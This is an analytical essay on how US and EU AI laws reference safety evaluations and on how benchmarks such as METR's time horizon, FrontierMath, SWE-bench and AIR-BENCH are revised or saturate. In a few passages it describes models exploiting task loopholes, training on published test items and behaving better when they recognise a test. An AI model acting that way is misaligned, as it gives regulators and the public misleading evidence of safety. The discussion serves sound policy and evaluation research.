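California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess whether a model has reached them, and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk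 assessments and the results.

If kettles were regulated the way California's SB 53 regulates AI, each maker would write and publish its own plan for preventing scalds and pay up to $1 million for each breach. One maker could test its kettles by pushing them over ten times and another by pulling them off a worktop. Either could change its test at any time if it published the new plan and its reasons within thirty days. A September 2025 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

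New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has enacted a third law on the same template, SB 315, summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 adds a requirement for a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first in the country.

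The Illinois audit checks the developer's conduct more than the model. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. But if the developer faithfully follows a framework that relies on a weak evaluation, the auditor could still report full compliance.

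The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is more demanding about testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but the Act does not specify the protocols. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that providers can sign and use to show that they comply. Its safety chapter gives examples of suitable methods, such as question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and sets conditions for using them rigorously. It does not fix a set of tasks or a pass criterion. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard for these duties, providers that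 follow it will be presumed to comply, and that standard could contain an exact test.

Some state laws refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, used the framework as one standard for judging a firm's risk programme. Colorado postponed the Act in 2025 before it took effect, so it is better evidence of how legislators draft such references than of what firms must do now. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a firm that finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's companion document on generative AI or another recognised framework. A firm can follow either NIST document without running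 any particular evaluation.

The US federal government tests AI models under agreements with their developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreements are not regulations and set no public pass criterion, and the government can change what it tests from one model to the next.

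Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 deal with who may do the testing. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the statute. Developers do not have to hire these organizations, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of the controls that firms use to comply with California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

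| What a law can fix | Where it appears | Who chooses the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess a model's risks | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315, EU AI Act | Mostly the developer |
| Named framework | Colorado's 2024 Act, Texas | The firm, guided by NIST |
| Numerical threshold | 10²⁶ operations in three states, 10²⁵ in the EU | Nobody, because the number only decides which models the law covers |
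| Approved testers | SB 813, AB 1405 | The tester |
| Test procedure with a pass criterion | None of these laws | Does not apply |

### References without a date

The AI laws mostly avoid the problems of a static reference by not naming an edition. Colorado's Act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, and the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the generative AI document. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards that suit the system, to the extent they are available. It also lets licensed accountants meet some of its requirements by following their profession's standards.

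The rule against dynamic references binds federal agencies, not state legislatures, so states can write laws that refer to the latest version of a document. One objection to dynamic references still applies, which is that they let someone outside the legislature change what the law means. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove mentions of misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. If NIST revises its generative AI document in the same way, a firm in Texas will be able to defend itself by following the revised version, although no Texas legislator has voted on it.

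More seriously, nobody can say exactly what these phrases require. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent" and without comprehensive standards. These groups had an interest in delaying audits, but few people would claim that generally accepted standards for auditing AI developers exist yet. Their letter appears in *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July.

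Suppose that in 2029 an Illinois auditor uses a method that was respectable in 2027, and the state's attorney general claims that best practice has since changed. The developer could argue, as Chrysler did, that it had no fair notice. If a court agreed, the state would have a strong reason to name an exact method next time, since a dated document is much easier to enforce. An undated reference can't freeze a test, but after its first serious lawsuit it may be replaced by a dated reference that could.

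California's SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill also allow reliance on a federal document only while its requirements are strict enough. Under SB 53, a state office may accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document on reporting safety incidents in place of compliance with its own reporting rules, provided the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. If they no longer are, the office must revoke its acceptance. The Illinois bill has a similar arrangement, but the federal document must also require independent audits. Neither provision concerns a test, but both show that legislators can refer to an outside document without accepting every later change to it.

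On this evidence, incorporation by reference is not freezing any AI evaluation in 2026. The closest thing to a frozen measure is a number that the legislatures wrote directly into the law.

### The training-compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the first run and 4 × 10²⁵ for later training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold, so the law covers the model. The threshold only determines which models the law covers, like a rule that only kettles larger than one litre have to take the fall test. Exceeding it does not mean that a model has failed a test.

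The threshold of 10²⁶ operations can go out of date in two directions. Suppose that in 2025 a developer needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. By 2026 a developer needs only 8 × 10²⁵, and a model with the same ability falls outside the law, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Meanwhile, the leading developers may be training with ten times the threshold, so that a model just above it is no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

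SB 53 leans towards raising it. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier. The Legislature accepts, in the findings at the start of the Act, that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require another law. A legislator worried mainly about the biological weapon in the example would therefore get little help from the annual recommendations.

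The laws also differ in who may change the number.

| Law | Threshold, in operations | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | The General Assembly, after reports from a state agency that begin by January 2029 |
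| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Probably only the legislature |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Set by a state agency from January 2027 | The Government Operations Agency |

The European route is the quickest on paper. The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its benchmark results.

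California twice considered giving this power to officials. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the vetoed bill would have let the Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change, by regulation, which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and had the Department of Technology make recommendations instead. The 2025 committee analysis attributes this change, too, to opposition.

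The opponents had a reasonable case. The threshold decides who has to obey the law, so an agency that cut it to a tenth could bring many more firms under the law without a vote. Developers also plan large training runs well in advance, and SB 53 requires the Department to consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will cover it. The drawback is that any change needs a new bill, and the Department's report does not oblige legislators to introduce one.

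New York falls between these approaches. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new office in the Department of Financial Services has rulemaking authority. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes this as a power to implement the Act as needed. Such a power does not normally include rewriting a statute's definitions, so the office probably cannot change the number in them.

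Because three states use the same number, each has less reason to change it alone. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish much the same documents for New York and Illinois, so it would save very little and has little reason to lobby in California. If California instead lowered its threshold to 10²⁵, newly covered developers would object to duties they didn't face in the other two states. This is close to the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described. A federal definition could solve the problem, and SB 53 requires the Department to align its recommendations with one as far as this is consistent with the Act's purposes.

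The compute threshold is not yet entrenched, because nobody has shown that another measure would be better and worth its cost. A capability test would measure the hazard more directly, but developers can't run one before the model is trained, and scores depend heavily on the harness. Compute is easy to estimate in advance, and outsiders can sometimes check it. The best candidate for an improvement is the European combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate smaller models. If that proves workable, and the three states still use a compute threshold alone in the 2030s because nobody could pass an amendment, their threshold will fit the definition of entrenchment well.

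### How much protection an audit gives

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) prints its successive versions, which show how much the legal value of an AI certificate fell before the governor signed the law.

In the first AI version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the rest of it is proved. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", though it would not have covered intentional misconduct. Under the next version, a certificate would only have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. A later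 rewrite replaced the certificates and the presumption with a state commission. In July 2026 a committee amendment added the clause that survives in section 8898.4 of the Government Code, which says that an audit performed under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

Of the four effects a passed test can have in court, the certificate went from nearly a bar to a presumption, and an audit now counts only as evidence. The change matters for entrenchment because a developer with an affirmative defence would have had a strong reason to protect whatever evaluation earned it. None of the versions named that evaluation, but a developer could have stayed with a certifier whose evaluations its models passed, and opposed any attempt by the Attorney General to tighten the certifiers' minimum requirements. Competition between certifiers might have made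 this worse, since a developer seeking legal protection would prefer the certifier least likely to refuse a certificate.

The enacted clause gives developers much less to defend. It makes relevant whether an audit took place and does not mention passing, so an injured person may be able to point to an audit that found problems. SB 813 also defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a firm needs to comply with state law. An earlier version defined it as an assessment of whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. An audit that found the company's controls in good order would be weak evidence about whether its model gave a particular user dangerous advice, though it might still impress a jury.

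Colorado's 2024 Act and the Texas law go further in one respect, because a firm that meets their conditions can defeat a claim or gain a presumption in its favour. Colorado's Act would have presumed that a firm used reasonable care if it met the Act's requirements. But in both states only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the protection applies to state penalties and not to lawsuits by injured customers. Both laws also refer to the newest NIST document, so a firm that keeps to an old edition loses its defence if that edition no longer matches the new one. This gives firms a reason to keep up, although they could still lobby NIST not to change the document.

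Under the frontier laws, passing a test does not protect a developer from liability. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of them, much like the saving clause in the vehicle safety act. A person harmed by a frontier model can therefore still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, if that law allows the claim.

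Liability protection thus plays little part in these laws, mainly because California's legislators changed their minds between drafts. That could change elsewhere. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the committee that Ohio was considering its own bill on verification organisations, HB 628, and the next legislature may decide differently how much a certificate should count in court. Congress could also decide that federal AI rules displace state lawsuits, as federal rules do for some medical devices.

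### Deadlines and reviews

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, almost sixteen months after the governor signed the law. This is fast compared with OSHA's rulemaking, but agencies often miss such deadlines, as NHTSA has. The Government Operations Agency must then review its criteria regularly and revise them to reflect changes in technology, law and industry practice.

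These criteria cover the verifiers' expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest, so changing an evaluation doesn't require changing a rule. Suppose a verifier proposes a benchmark in its application, the agency designates the verifier in January 2028, and the benchmark is saturated by summer. The verifier can switch to a harder one immediately because the statute doesn't require anyone's approval, though the agency could add that condition. CPSC, by contrast, needed a rulemaking to change the soap in its clothing test.

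The verifier could also switch to an easier benchmark just as quickly. It has to report changes to its methods once a year, and its first report is due no sooner than twelve months after its designation, so officials might not hear about the switch until 2029. Developers pay the verifier. The law forbids payments that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes one verifier's methods can hire another the following year. Writing the exact test into law would protect the public from this kind of drift toward easier tests.

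The committee also weakened the duty to review. The version before it in July 2026 required a review "at least annually", and the committee changed this to "regularly" so that the commission then planned would not be constantly carrying out reviews as its work accumulated. That is a fair concern for a small body with many standards, but it is hard to show that an agency has broken a duty to review "regularly", and a review does not have to lead to a revision. SB 53 is stricter with developers, which must review their own frameworks at least once a year.

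The California Chamber of Commerce was unsure whether the commission would have to adopt its standards through the state's Administrative Procedure Act, California's equivalent of federal notice-and-comment rulemaking, and warned of "quasi-regulatory standards" that escaped the usual safeguards. It also doubted that seven commissioners could master every field that uses AI. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave the work to the agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It is still unclear whether the agency must follow the Act when it sets its criteria. AB 1405 states that any regulations under it must go through the ordinary process, while SB 813 only requires the agency to develop its criteria and publish them online. Requiring the full process for every revision would slow updates but give firms notice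 and a chance to comment.

### Whether fixing institutions is enough

Laws about a technology that changes as quickly as AI may be out of date when they take effect. California's registry of auditors opens in 2029, and the criteria for verifiers may not appear until 2028. Developers will have released many new models by then. In its letter to the committee, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 813, made the common argument that technical requirements in a statute risk becoming obsolete before anyone implements them. It praised the bill for creating a standing body that could keep its standards current.

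The letter described a version of the bill that included a commission the Legislature later removed, but the argument also applies to the final law. A statute that specifies only who may test and how they must behave stays usable when the evaluations change. For now, the reply is largely right about the three legal mechanisms. Undated references can't tie a firm to an old edition, audits give developers too little protection in court for them to defend the audits, and verifiers can change their methods without a rulemaking.

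But institutions can also become hard to change. The first AI version of SB 813 would have designated certifiers for renewable three-year terms. The enacted statute sets no term and requires procedures only for suspending or terminating a designation, for reasons such as poor documentation, conflicts of interest or failure to follow appropriate standards. A verifier with outdated methods might therefore keep its designation, and the first verifiers would have a commercial interest in criteria that suit them. The agency could still add an expiry date to its own requirements. Registration under AB 1405 looks less troublesome, since a university group with a better evaluation would mainly have to pay a fee and describe its services and procedures.

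It is also unclear whether legislators left out exact tests because they had learned from cases like the child-seat bench. They may simply have had no suitable tests to include. Anthropic wrote in 2024, in a passage the committee quotes, that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" as a standard for AI systems. The industry also opposed mandatory audits, and the opponents won that argument in California in 2025. If suitable tests emerge or the opposition weakens, the next laws may be quite different.

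Some influential people already want a different kind of law. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He proposed that qualified third parties test models above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, and that the government block or reverse the release of those that fall short of high safety standards. Under a less strict discussion draft by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed organisations would check twice a year whether large developers comply with the law and whether their safeguards are adequate. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's two laws are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

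Amodei's proposal would trigger the legal mechanisms, because a government that stops a release must be able to defend the decision in court. A developer whose model failed would ask which tasks the model had to attempt, under which harness, and what score it needed, and the developer would be entitled to those answers before the test. The government would therefore need to publish a dated procedure, and any later improvement might need a new rule. Developers whose models had passed could cite the result if sued, and might not welcome a harder test. How much of this happened would depend on details that Congress has not yet settled, particularly whether the law itself named the evaluations or let an expert body replace them.

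## Whether comparability and sunk costs would hold AI evaluations in place

If Congress passed the kind of law that Amodei proposes, some AI evaluations would become codified tests. Developers and officials might then defend an old evaluation because scores from a new one would not be comparable with past scores, or because they had already spent money on the old one. No law requires a particular evaluation yet, so the organisations that run evaluations revise them when they see a reason to. Their recent revisions show how much a new version disrupts comparison with old results, and how much of that comparability evaluators can restore.

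### How evaluators revise their tests

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, gives each model a "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person needs for a task that METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026 METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The removals and changes mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. METR then retested 14 models.

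| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the limit on the old tasks and above it on the new ones, although the model had not changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and its old range for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes. A regulator could have kept both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same side of the limit as before by raising it to four hours, an easy adjustment with so few models near the limit.

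METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The fix changed only the calculation, so METR could apply it to existing results. Other choices that METR considers reasonable matter more. About 15 percent of its tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. If the law set a limit of eight hours, the evaluator's decision to include or exclude the public tasks would determine whether the model exceeded it, and the developer would want that decision written into the rule.

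Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had to make a bigger repair to its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of mathematics problems that experts wrote and Epoch AI mostly keeps secret. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version a month later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original set.

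After Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark, scores rose across the board but model rankings stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Nineteen of the 50 original Tier 4 problems needed correction or removal, so a model that solved every sound problem could have scored as little as 62 percent. A law that treated a high score on the original version as a sign of danger would have relied on scores that understated what models could do.

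OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified instead of repairing it. The test asks a model to fix real faults in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI helped create this version in August 2024, when experts reviewed 1,699 problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. Those made up 16 percent of the whole set. If nobody could solve them, the highest legitimate score was about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9.

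Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, so each had evidently been trained on that material. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rates the test as flawed, which matters because OpenAI sells models and may have its own reasons to drop a benchmark.

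OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the successor's tasks are broken. A regulator that had switched to SWE-bench Pro at once would have adopted another faulty test, an example of the excess momentum that Farrell and Saloner described.

### Withdrawn models and changing software

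Evaluators can in principle give an old AI model a new test, but this takes work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs for each model. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated.

Evaluators therefore re-run tests selectively. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems discovered in January 2026. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI re-graded the stored answers. The other problem was itself wrong, and Epoch AI gave the corrected version only to models that had scored above 10 percent on the tier. METR re-ran 14 of the 33 models it had rated. Some of the rest had been far behind the leaders, some needed different software, and others were no longer available to the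 public.

Withdrawn models are a problem mainly for people who study trends. METR had to combine old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models to draw a trend line starting in 2019. A regulator checking compliance cares about the models that developers offer now, which it can still test. The developer of a withdrawn model presumably still has a copy, so the obstacle to re-running it is usually access. Anyone can re-run a model that its developer has published for download.

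The surrounding software is harder to hold constant. When METR moved its old tasks to a new evaluation program, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. The difference almost disappeared on the new tasks, so the software accounted for only a small part of METR's revision. But software can also have a very large effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with different software. A law meant to produce comparable results would have to specify the software as well as the tasks.

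Many evaluations also use a commercial AI model as the grader. If its owner withdraws that model, nobody can run the test as written. NIST could make a substitute for the old Pall Mall cigarette, but it could not make one for a company's secret model without the company's help. A law that named such a grader would eventually have to be amended, or it would require a test that no laboratory could perform.

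### Fourteen months

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Other evaluations have become outdated about as fast.

| Evaluation | What happened | Time taken |
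|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI went from launching it to rejecting it | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | Leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours | Just over 3 months |

Even OSHA's fastest significant standard took longer than 14 months. If a regulator had started work on the day Tier 4 launched and taken OSHA's average of almost eight years, the benchmark would have been saturated for more than six years by the time the rule was final.

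This comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed, because the corrected problems raised scores on their own. Saturation is also less of a problem for a law than for a researcher. If a law required strict security for any model that scored above 50 percent, it would still cover every leading model after saturation, which might be what the legislature wanted. But officials would need a harder test within about a year if they had to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one, for example to reserve the strictest duties for the more capable one.

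Still, people can see a capability test saturate because developers publish their scores, which approach 100 percent. Researchers then write harder problems because they want to know which model is best. Saturation was less obvious on SWE-bench Verified, where the real ceiling was probably well below 100 percent, but slowing progress still prompted OpenAI to investigate.

### When every model passes

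A safety test can become outdated without any sign that it has. If every model refuses every dangerous request in the test, the regulator has the result it wanted, and nobody competes to write a harder test.

Suppose a test consists of 1,000 published harmful requests, and a model passes if it refuses at least 990. In 2027 a model refuses 992 of them, and 90 percent of similar requests that are not on the list. By 2029 the developer has trained a successor on the published list. It refuses 999, but only 85 percent of new requests. The official score has improved, but the share of new requests that get a harmful answer has risen from 10 to 15 percent. The compliance records would look the same if the model had become safer. A model that recognises the test and behaves better during it would produce the same misleading record, even if it had never been trained on the questions.

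The way evaluators look for errors makes this worse. OpenAI's engineers checked the scoring of SWE-bench Verified by examining problems that a model had often failed. A surprising failure is a good clue to a broken test, but this method reveals little about problems on which a bad answer passes. A safety test that every model passes produces no failures to examine. Undeserved passes do occur in SWE-bench Pro, where human reviewers picked weak checking, which lets an incomplete answer through, as the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1 percent.

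Tests for dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a low score on them is reassuring. Epoch AI disclosed that connection errors interrupted 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems it gave to the model Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the scoring rules generally counted those as wrong answers. In a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the same errors would have made the model look safer.

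Outsiders can check an AI system by asking it new questions, much as they checked Volkswagen's cars on the road, but a licence may forbid this. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a start-up that offered its AI platform to a prominent law school on terms that prohibited any "test or review". The two sides removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. It may have been boilerplate, but a smaller customer might not have noticed it.

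New questions can show how much an old score overstates a model's safety. AIR-BENCH, first released in 2024, measures how often models refuse harmful requests in categories taken from government rules and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) rewrote every request and compared 14 models on the old and new English versions, using the same AI grader for both. A score of 1 means that the model always refused, and 0 that it always complied. Scores on the new requests were 0.06 lower on average, but some models dropped much further. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62.

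These drops do not prove that anyone trained on the old requests. The new requests are more realistic, and half of those in the sample open with an appeal to authority, which may work better on some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same on both versions, so the new set was not harder for every model. Whatever the cause, a regulator who had only the 2024 requests would have thought Kimi K2 safer than Grok 4.3, and the new set reverses that order.

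GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions. Naphade and colleagues attribute this entirely to filters that blocked every request before it reached the model. These filters are a safeguard for people who use the product through them, but a regulator can't learn anything from the scores about the models behind the filters. A filter that also blocked harmless requests would score just as well, because the benchmark doesn't count those.

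### What a changing test gives up

AIR-BENCH Live updates itself. A program searches 16 policy and government sources for new AI rules, and an AI model sorts each clause into an existing risk category or proposes a new one. AI models then write the test requests, criticise and revise them, and translate them into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. People can review the results at several points. The first update increased the number of risk categories from 314 to 335, adding ones such as the theft of AI models.

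The 21 new categories have no earlier scores, so nobody can tell whether models have improved on them. The old categories keep their names but contain different requests. Running both versions on every model would allow old and new scores to be compared, but it would take two tests instead of one and still not settle where to set the pass limit. The published scores can illustrate this if we suppose a pass limit of 0.65 on the old requests.

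| Model | Old requests | Pass at 0.65? | New requests | Pass at 0.59? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.91 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.62 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | Yes | 0.49 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | No | 0.64 | Yes |

Lowering the limit by the average difference of 0.06 reverses two verdicts. To keep DeepSeek V3.2 legal, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 0.49, which would also pass Llama 3.3 and at least one other model that had failed. The example of the two cars at 42 showed the same problem, but these scores are real.

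Epoch AI has gone further with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that no human has solved. A problem leaves the set once a person or an AI system solves it, so Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reports no percentage score for individual systems. Such a test can't saturate in the usual way, but a law could hardly set a pass criterion for it. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* announced in September 2026, is a compromise. It fixes a list of 68 problems that were open in August and gives each system the same budget for attempting them, so results stay comparable until the list runs out.

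A lack of comparable data would probably not hold an AI evaluation in place, because evaluators can usually run the old and new versions on every model on sale within weeks. Comparability could still slow a change when the law contains a limit, because developers would fight over the new number as carmakers did. Fleet averaging would not soften the change for a developer that depends on a single leading model. Europe did replace its driving test for cars, which suggests that such a fight delays a change but does not prevent it.

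### What an evaluation costs

Copying a software test costs almost nothing, so an AI evaluation has no equivalent of the ten rigs that the kettle makers would have to replace. The expensive part is expert labour. Typical FrontierMath problems take a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 expert judgements, three for each of 1,699 problems, and at least 828 more to recheck 138 of the problems.

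Measuring how long people take on the same tasks is expensive too. METR contracts professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks it gives to models. Its new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and when it published the set it had measured human times for only five of them. If METR paid three people $100 an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, to attempt each of the 31 tasks, and each attempt took eight hours, it would pay $74,400. Longer tasks cost more, and METR needs longer ones as models improve. Estimating the times is cheaper but imprecise. METR's analysis suggests that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four, so a task estimated at eight hours could take less than two or more than 32.

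These sums are small beside a leading developer's revenue, and they do not multiply with the number of firms as spending on rigs does, because one set of tasks can test every developer's models. If the ten kettle makers could share one $2 million rig, switching would be clearly worthwhile even if the gain were only $15 million. Task sets also lose their value quickly. A crash hall may serve for decades, but once a task set is saturated or has leaked, its owner has little investment left to protect.

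The harder question is who pays for the next set of problems, because every developer can benefit from a test that another one funded. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and got exclusive access to part of it in return. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and that Epoch AI withheld the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. This is reassuring, but eight problems are too few to show whether OpenAI's access helped its model.

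Secure facilities last longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should see confidential material, such as a model's internals and training process, under strict controls, for example on the developer's premises. But a secure room is useful for any evaluation, so its owner has no reason to prefer an old evaluation to a new one.

Paperwork may give firms a stronger reason to resist a change of standard. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, recommend that providers assemble a structured file that links each claim to a test report and each report to the law. They also warn that repeating a full evaluation after every change to a model can be prohibitively expensive. A provider that had built such a file around one harmonised standard would have to redo much of it for another, and might reasonably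 ask the EU to keep the old standard for a few more years.

### Auditors with old tasks to reuse

An AI auditor that writes its own tasks bears the cost of a new test, whereas a product-testing laboratory can profit when a test changes.

Suppose an auditor spends $3 million on a secret set of tasks and audits six developers a year. If it replaces the tasks every year, they add $500,000 to the cost of each audit. If it uses them for three years, they add about $167,000. An auditor that keeps its old tasks can therefore charge much less than a competitor that replaces them every year. The developers would not object, because they pay the fee and already know roughly how to score well on the test. The people a stale safety test fails to protect would lose, and they would have no way of knowing that it was stale.

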